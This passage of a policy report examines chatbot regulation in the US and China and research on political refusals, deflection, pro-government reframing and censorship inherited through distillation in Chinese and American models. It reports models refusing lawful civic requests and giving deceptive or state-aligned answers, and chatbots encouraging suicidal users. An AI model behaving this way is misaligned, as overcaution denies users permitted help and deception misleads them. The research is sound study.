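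Detection also produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Of every million users, it will flag 1,350 who are at risk and 9,985 who are not, so about one alert in eight is correct. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, but calling that person's mother or employer could do a good deal of harm. China's duty to notify contacts therefore needs much more accurate detection than the American referrals.

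### Free speech and privacy

The reminders are probably the safest of the American rules under the First Amendment, because they state a plain fact and do not limit what a chatbot can discuss. New York's ban on personal opinions and flattery is more open to challenge. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, so protecting children does not by itself justify limiting speech. States have more room to restrict minors' access to sexual material, and in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for online pornography.

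Supporters can reply that these laws regulate a product's design rather than anyone's opinions, since a chatbot has no views. In 2025, at an early stage of the Setzer case, the judge was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no appeal ruling. The supporters' argument is stronger for rules on memory settings and time limits than for a rule about which sentences a chatbot may produce.

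Vague wording makes the free-speech problem worse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Companies can in principle switch off the unsafe features, but a feature counts as unsafe if it produces a prohibited output at any point in a conversation, and no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a teenager. California's standard of reasonable measures is more realistic and gives companies less reason to exclude minors altogether.

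The privacy objection is that protecting children requires companies to learn more about everyone. In New York, an adult cannot pass the age check just by stating an age. The law reduces the intrusion by requiring operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must normally delete the age data immediately after the check. California lets operators skip the age check if they apply the child protections to all users. This protects privacy better, but adults would then face the same restrictions as children.

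China's rules are more intrusive because providers must watch for emotional dependence and hold the contact details of someone close to the user. Users can delete their chat histories, and providers generally may not share them with third parties without consent, but providers must cooperate with official inspections. People often tell a companion chatbot things they would not tell anyone else, and someone who fears that the provider will alert their family, or that officials will read the conversation, may not mention suicidal thoughts.

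## The US federal government: ideological neutrality and pressure on state laws

California and New York can penalise a company when its companion chatbot breaks their rules. The US federal government has no general law on what chatbots may tell people. Instead, it has set conditions on the models it buys and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Both policies rest mainly on executive orders, which are the president's instructions to federal agencies and cannot repeal state laws.

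### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It lets agencies buy only large language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

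Under a large exception to the second principle, developers may build partisan judgments into a model's answers if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can make these judgments known by disclosing documents such as the model's system instructions. A model with an openly stated slant could therefore, in theory, satisfy the neutrality rule.

The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It does not name the product, but Google had suspended Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 over very similar mistakes. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, so its requirements apply only to federal purchases.

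### What vendors must show

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force until 11 December 2027, when it expires unless the budget office decides otherwise.

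Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, resources for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, especially if the public will use the model. It might request the system instructions, the results of bias tests or a description of what the filters block.

It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules, including a US state's. A company that retrained its model to pass China's core-values tests might therefore have to tell an American agency.

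Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where they can. If a vendor breaches the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The requirements are optional for models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences.

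The guidance contains no pass mark like those in China's standard. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Without a fixed test, vendors can choose their own methods, but officials also have a lot of discretion. An agency could overlook a favoured vendor's biases or treat a few awkward answers from another vendor as a breach.

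### What a neutral answer would be

Suppose an analyst at the Department of Labor asks a model whether raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour would destroy jobs. The model could try to be neutral by balancing the two sides, refusing to answer, or giving the answer best supported by the evidence.

A balanced answer might give equal space to employers who predict closures and unions who predict higher spending. This avoids favouring a party, but the analyst does not learn which prediction has better support. Equal space can also mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side, as it does on whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election.

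A single refusal favours neither party, but it gives the analyst no useful information and is hard to reconcile with the duty to answer factual questions truthfully. A pattern of refusals can also be partisan, for example if a model declines to discuss the minimum wage but readily discusses tax cuts.

The model has to weigh the evidence to give the best-supported answer. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that gradually raising the federal minimum wage to $15 would eliminate about 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. In a 2019 paper, Doruk Cengiz and colleagues found little change in the number of low-wage jobs after 138 state increases, although those increases were much smaller. A fair answer might be that some job losses are likely but their size is uncertain. This seems closest to truth-seeking, but people will disagree about which studies deserve the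 most weight.

Even perfect evidence would not settle whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, because people weigh jobs against higher pay differently. A model can describe that disagreement without picking a side. So for many questions, neutrality could reasonably mean giving the best-supported answer to the factual parts and presenting the competing values evenly.

This division is harder to apply where the order treats a subject of research as ideology. The order's description of DEI includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". In an experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies. Applications with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a response. A model that reported this finding would follow the first principle,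 but an official might think it broke the second. Vought's restatement of the principles omits the words "such as DEI", which makes the principles read more evenly, but those words are still in the order.

### How vendors responded and how they measure bias

The order addressed a real concern. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left.

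The large developers kept selling to the government. Within a month of the order, OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered agencies their chatbots for $1. Both then published tests of political bias, OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in November. The order was probably one reason, though both had worked on reducing political bias before.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political positions, for example an argument that the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better and an argument that the Republicans' is. A separate model then checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well argued. Vought mentions the same general method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics, as an example of what vendors could report.

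Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe today's chatbots.

The test also measured how often a model acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their scores for even-handedness were almost identical. A purchaser who wanted balance within each answer would prefer Opus 4.1, but one who wanted a model to write the requested essay might prefer Sonnet 4.5.

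One weakness is that Anthropic used its own model as the main judge. A more basic problem is that a model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would look perfectly even-handed. A model that refused both requests would also treat the two sides alike, which is why Anthropic counted refusals separately. The test therefore measures part of the second principle but barely measures truth-seeking.

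### The order against state AI laws

On the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes state regulation as a patchwork that burdens companies, especially start-ups, and alleges that states increasingly require companies to embed ideological bias in their models. The only law it names is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

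The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants.

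The order also required the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety. This exception would protect much of what California and New York require of companion chatbots. But it applies only to the proposed bill, so it does not stop the task force from suing over such laws. State election deepfake laws are not among the exceptions.

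### Whether a state can force a company to deceive

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. The agency proposed its answer in July 2026 in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the reasoning in detail in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026).

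The argument starts from the claim that AI companies have led users to expect answers that serve the users' own aims as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its model towards another goal therefore misleads them. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, with no exception for companies obeying a state law. A state law that requires such steering thus conflicts with federal law, which prevails. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as deception because nobody intends them.

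The argument is vulnerable where developers can disclose the changes they make. Suppose a hiring tool scores women lower than men, and its developer adjusts the scores because Colorado law could make the developer liable for the difference. An employer who expected a pure prediction of job performance might feel misled. But if the developer clearly tells employers about the adjustment, it can comply with Colorado law without deceiving anyone. The FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent liability for deception, although a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

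The original score also may not have been the truthful one. If past managers underrated women and the tool learned from their ratings, the adjusted score might predict performance better. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), another law firm's commentary, similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

The argument is stronger for a law that requires a model to give false answers and hide the reason, but states seldom pass such laws. Laws that require notices, risk assessments or crisis referrals do not require false answers, so the theory would not affect most of them. Arnold & Porter add that the FTC might argue more broadly that laws like Colorado's obstruct federal policy by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully.

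The FTC's draft could affect models well beyond federal contracts. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the draft's examples of steering include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Deflecting a question could therefore count as deception, though openly refusing to answer probably would not. This distinction is sensible as a test of honesty, but the FTC would have to decide which answers a company had distorted. EFF (2026), a digital rights group writing with two others, argues that this would make the agency a judge of acceptable viewpoints and violate the First Amendment. It also warns that vague rules would let officials pressure developers informally. The FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading claims about products.

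### What courts and Congress had done by late 2026

xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, before the AI Act took effect. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It did not rely on the deception theory in its main claim. According to the Justice Department, the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

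Three days later the court approved a pause that both sides had requested. Colorado may not penalise any violation that occurs before the 15th day after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Governor Jared Polis signed such a replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, on 14 May. Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled on the challenge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

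Federal pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's law, but it has not produced a precedent against other states. xAI, suing on its own, failed to get an injunction against California's law on disclosing training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It also failed to get one against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, and appealed in both cases.

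The agencies have also moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, but Jenner & Block (2026) reported in May that it had still not appeared. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to override state law.

Congress has much firmer legal authority than the president to override state laws, but has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House sent Congress a new framework in March 2026. By June, federal legislation had stalled and states were passing more targeted laws, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026).

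The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state protections for minors and state rules for deployers and users, so it would probably leave most state content rules in place. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to set only a minimum standard that states could exceed. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027.

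### A buyer's condition and a values mandate

The table compares the neutrality condition with China's duty to uphold core socialist values.

| | US neutrality condition | China's values duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| What follows from a breach | A chance to correct it, then loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | Orders to correct, fines or suspension of the service |
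| Who can challenge it | Vendors can dispute contract decisions and bring constitutional claims. The order gives nobody a new right to sue | Companies can appeal against penalties, but courts cannot strike down the rule for violating free speech |

The two rules are arguably alike in kind, because both let a government describe acceptable political content vaguely and then judge whether a company has complied. The American order also identifies one side's ideas as the main danger. A developer may change its public chatbot to keep its federal customers, especially since nobody can be sure which answers an official will object to. The FTC's draft strengthens this argument because it would let the government police ideological steering in models it does not buy.

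The opposing view is that a government department, like any buyer, can decide what it needs and has good reason not to want partisan answers in its own work. A company that disagrees can decline the contract and keep selling its model to everyone else, or it can give agencies a version with different system instructions. A provider that wants to serve the Chinese public has no such choice under China's duty.

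American constitutional law gives some support to both views. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt an official position on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. The government may set the terms of the programme it funds, but it may not use the money to control what recipients express outside that programme. By that test, an agency could require a neutral model for its own staff, but it would have a much weaker case for cancelling a contract over what the company's public chatbot told other users.

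## Experiments on political refusals in Chinese and American models

Several research teams have found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than American ones. This gap alone doesn't show that Chinese law caused the refusals, because the models also differ in training data, design and their developers' commercial choices. For example, a company whose customers mostly want help with homework might avoid politics under any law. The ideal experiment would train the same model twice, once under each country's rules. Developers don't do this, so researchers look for patterns that these other differences don't explain well, such as a model helping to plan a petition in Canada but refusing to help with the same petition in China.

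### Comparing models by country

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

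Error rates differed less clearly between the Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so 8% of the time, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The error could be a result of censorship or an ordinary hallucination by a model trained on little text about him.

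Two checks make a purely technical explanation less likely. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weakness cannot fully explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. The models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, which would fit with censored Chinese text having shaped them, but this difference was much smaller than the one between the two countries' models.

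ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one of them whose tested version predated the Interim Measures of August 2023. That fits the theory that the law increased refusals, but one model is weak evidence, especially since ChatGLM came out of academic research. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the gap. Seven of their nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

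### The same request in different countries

Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

The main experiment used 216 lawful, nonviolent requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. They covered 18 policy topics, such as pension reform, with 12 versions of each. The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy, and wanted either to organise other people or to research and write something alone. Each request was set in China, a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns. Only the place names and the name of the government differed between settings. The pension reform requests, for example, used Chengdu and Xi'an for China,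 and Paris and Toulouse for the foreign democracy. Another 12 requests with no political content, such as one about a charity book drive for a library, served as controls.

The table shows how often the models explicitly refused the political requests in English.

| Request | Chinese models | American models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
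| Set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues predicted that Chinese models would refuse more often when a request concerned China, and the difference was about 62 percentage points. The models treated invented towns much like foreign cities, so naming a place does not by itself explain the effect. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The same model received both requests, so its general caution cannot explain the difference.

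The American models also refused more when a request named China, though the effect was much smaller. One possible reason is that organising a protest is far more dangerous in China than in the United States, so a model trained to avoid harm may refuse in order to protect the user. This might also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but it does not easily explain why they refused 24% of requests to write something alone in support of the government.

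**Organising people.** Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted, correctly, that Chinese models would refuse to help with organising even when the cause was pro-government. The refusal rate rose from 24% for solitary work to 54% for organising among pro-government requests, and from 42% to 66% among anti-government requests. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points and opposing the government raised it by 15.

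This result varies a lot between companies. Organising raised Doubao's refusals by 49 points but had almost no effect on DeepSeek's. Refusals of the apolitical controls also rose by 8 points when they involved organising, which leaves about 19 points attributable to politics. That remainder is statistically significant with topics as the independent units, but not with the four models as the units. The finding is therefore good evidence about these models but much weaker evidence about Chinese models in general.

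**Refusing criticism.** The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that asked them to criticise a government policy but not to help organise people. As Liu and colleagues had predicted, this was far above the rate of about 4% for comparable apolitical requests. The models' restrictions therefore seem broader than the censorship described in the earlier research.

Most of the models could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism 95% of the time. Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising people in China. The refusals may reflect companies' fear of penalties, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out the training data or side effects of ordinary safety training as causes.

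**Politics compared with other harms.** A separate test used 58 pairs of harmful requests, each with one political request (such as helping to rig an election) and one non-political request. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. The Chinese models refused 100% of the non-political requests and the American models 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. The gap was therefore 18.4 points larger for political requests, as predicted.

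With only eight models, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The difference also depends heavily on which American models are included. Gemini refused only 21% of the political requests, and the difference disappears without Gemini and GPT-4o.

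**Strength of enforcement.** The last prediction was that frequent refusal would not mean strong enforcement, and the results supported it.

### From refusal to deflection

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Organising people had about the same effect as in English, but the effect of naming China fell from 62 points to about 18, partly because the models avoided the requests differently. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers redirected the user to official channels or hedged heavily without refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help raises the effect of naming China in the Chinese-language test to 32 points, although some of them did give part of the help requested.

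Chinese models may also be shifting over time from refusing political questions to answering them with the government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, asked nine open-weight models about politically sensitive subjects, mostly by showing them pictures. They counted refusals separately from answers that favoured the Chinese government's account, such as those describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers favouring the government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

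China's testing standard may encourage this, since it limits refusals but can pass answers that recite the official position. The experiment did not test that explanation, and there are others. The newer Qwen models are larger, and Yang and colleagues found that a model's bias depended on whether it recognised the subject of a picture, so some of the increase could come from better recognition. The category is also subjective. Three human experts often disagreed about which answers favoured the government, and the AI judge that produced the main figures missed more than half of the cases most of them identified.

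Yang and colleagues also found that Chinese models favoured the official account in 12.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for the other models. But only two of the nine models came from outside China, and the difference was not statistically significant when they compared whole models. Language had a more consistent effect, since all nine models favoured the official account more often in Chinese.

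The language of a question can greatly change a model's answer, even when the model clearly has the facts. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including some about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused those on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

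### A benchmark on Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) gave 17 models ten prompts about Taiwan's status, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in both Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both languages, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed them all. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests the lower English score may reflect deliberate training to promote Beijing's position abroad.

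The evidence for that suggestion is weak. DeepSeek's gap comes from four prompts that it passed in Chinese and failed in English. If language made no difference, four changes would all be in the same direction one time in eight. Ko's approximate test makes the gap look barely significant (p = 0.046), but the approximation is unreliable with so few prompts. No other model's language gap was significant even by that test. Ko also wrote the Chinese prompts in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have made the models draw more on Taiwanese sources.

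Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer could pass the benchmark only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. A model that described the dispute without taking a side might fail. A model's country of origin only partly predicted its score. Mistral Large 3, a French model, passed four prompts in Chinese and three in English, while China's MiniMax M2 passed five in Chinese and six in English.

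### Which layer holds the restriction

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts on which DeepSeek R1 avoided a proper answer, after removing any that American models flagged as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these prompts it skipped the reasoning, and 97% of the time it gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing. The downloadable version of R1 behaved the same way, so the restriction must be in the model's weights and does not depend on DeepSeek's own service.

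*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in both Qwen3 and a version of R1 that are associated with the Chinese government's positions.

Other restrictions are in the serving stack, the software through which users reach the model. When Ko tested Qwen3 Max through an online service, some prompts produced an error message instead of an answer, which suggests that a filter had stopped them. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's website sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation. If a company does not release its model's weights, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a restriction is in the model or the serving stack, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out.

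### Whether copies inherit it

Developers often build smaller models through distillation, training a student model on answers written by a teacher model. DeepSeek built six students of R1 from Qwen and Llama models and released them. When Naseh and colleagues gave these students the prompts that R1 had avoided, the students showed the same behaviour on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts.

Naseh and colleagues trained another model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. The new model avoided answering 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. The restrictions a student model inherits therefore seem to depend on whether its training examples include the restricted subjects, and very few such examples may be enough.

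Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, did find that the largest of DeepSeek's student models gave refusals matching the Party's positions. This is compatible with the low rates above because they searched for any topic the model refused and did not measure how often it refused. They also tested a version that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. The uncompressed model answered normally, but some refusals returned in a compressed copy, which stores the weights less precisely. Retraining may therefore suppress a restriction without fully removing it.

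In a more recent test, a student model did not inherit its teacher's censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained the student on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the student answered that there was. According to CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the student started as an OpenAI open-weight model and kept its original behaviour on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar foreign one, such as the famines of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. CTGT tested only one teacher and one student, and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

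*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, a research group, reached a more worrying conclusion. It tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese narratives. Developers who had removed the refusals often left subtler guidance in place, for example on religion or China's reputation. The study is qualitative, so it does not measure how often this happens.

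The two findings may be compatible. CTGT's student model started with an American model's weights and learned only from a Chinese model's answers, whereas a developer who adapts Qwen starts with weights shaped by all of Qwen's earlier training.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model without regulating its developer, by controlling the text the developer collects. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an open-weight model extra training on media coordinated by the Chinese state. The model's answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a comparison between countries, because the researchers changed the training data themselves.

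They also found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Neither is a Chinese product that had to pass China's tests, so the training data is a likelier explanation than compliance with Chinese law. Ko offers a similar explanation for why some American models did worse on Taiwan in Chinese. But ordinary Chinese writers may also be more favourable to their government than foreign writers are, so the language gap in commercial models can't be attributed to state media alone.

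The problem extends beyond China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in the datasets that developers use to train models.

These results weaken the common argument that if a downloaded Chinese model favours the Party's view, its developer must have trained it to do so. The developer may have, but the model may also have learned from text that decades of censorship had already shaped. Censored text is a weaker explanation for sudden refusals on a subject that the model can discuss accurately in another language.

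### Refusals and bias in American and European models

American models also refuse political requests, but in a different pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving ordinary claims, but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China that had appeared in mainstream Western reporting. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% and 83% respectively. It complied less often than DeepSeek with requests involving ordinary political claims, but its compliance was no lower when the claims were critical of China.

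Not every American model fits this pattern. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found a 38-point gap between how Amazon's Nova treated subjects sensitive to the Party and how it treated comparable ones. The paper suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible.

The American models that Liu and colleagues tested were also more sensitive to political sides on requests to organise people. The results imply that they refused about 8% of requests to organise support for a government policy and 22% of requests to organise opposition to one. The Chinese models refused far more of both, but the proportional difference was smaller.

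Poorly chosen prompts can make ordinary safety refusals look like censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, which most developers train their models to refuse. A researcher who tested only Chinese models with this set could easily have mistaken those refusals for censorship.

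Bias in the content of answers is common outside China too. According to Ko's summary, a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues found that most of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East leaned left or centre-left. Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions of parliamentary votes with real records from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and found that the models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. No American or European law requires models to lean this way, so a consistent political bias can arise from training data and developers' choices alone.

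Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They asked models from several regions to describe political figures in the six official UN languages. The moral judgements in the answers differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, although their developers all work under the same federal law.

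## How compliance filtering helps and hinders alignment

Whether compliance filtering helps alignment depends on what the law requires, how the provider complies, and whether the goal is honesty, helpfulness or avoiding harm. For example, a filter that stops a model from producing child abuse images makes it safer with very little effect on lawful users. Stopping the model from describing the 1989 crackdown in Beijing protects no user from harm, and may lead it to give false answers.

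### Where the law and alignment agree

The law and developers' own rules agree most clearly on sexual images of children. Most countries ban them, and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists them among the few things Claude must never produce, whatever its instructions. The law can also improve the data a model is trained on. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links used to train image generators, included links to more than 1,000 known abuse images. Anyone who had downloaded the full set of images probably possessed illegal material. The dataset's publisher withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024, so later image models had less of this material to learn from.

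A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is also misaligned by any reasonable standard, even where the criminal law is unclear because nobody intended the answer. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that poorly aligned chatbots drove people to suicide as one reason to continue alignment research, although their paper is mostly about how that research can be misused.

In such cases the law mainly makes companies spend more money and attention on safety. A company that skips safety testing saves the whole cost, while other people suffer much of the harm. The women whose photographs Grok altered were often not xAI's customers, so the company had little commercial reason to test for that abuse. In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not xAI, promised to keep child abuse material out of their training data and to test their models for it. A legal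 duty covers companies that make no such promise and prevents them from undercutting those that do.

Liability may have a similar effect. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI might have done this work anyway, but the lawsuit gave it another reason to do so and to publish the results.

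Legal duties can also misdirect effort. For example, California will count crisis referrals, so a company could improve its figures by showing a helpline number more often without making its chatbot any safer.

### Refusals, deflections and false answers

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many people died in Beijing in June 1989. If the chatbot is barred from discussing the subject, it could say so, talk about the city's history instead, or answer that nobody died.

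An open refusal withholds information without deceiving anyone. It tells users that the chatbot won't discuss the topic, so they can look elsewhere. The chatbot doesn't have to explain why, but any reason it gives must be true. "I can't discuss this" is honest, while "I have no information about this" is false if the chatbot has the information.

When a chatbot deflects a question, it may say nothing false, but it suggests that it has answered as well as it can. A historian would notice the omission but a student probably would not, so deflection is most misleading to people who know the least about the subject.

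A false answer conflicts with honesty most directly, because it leaves the student with a wrong belief and no reason to check it. A chatbot can honestly start an answer by attributing an official position ("The Chinese government says that..."), but the answer becomes misleading if it implies that nobody disputes the government's account.

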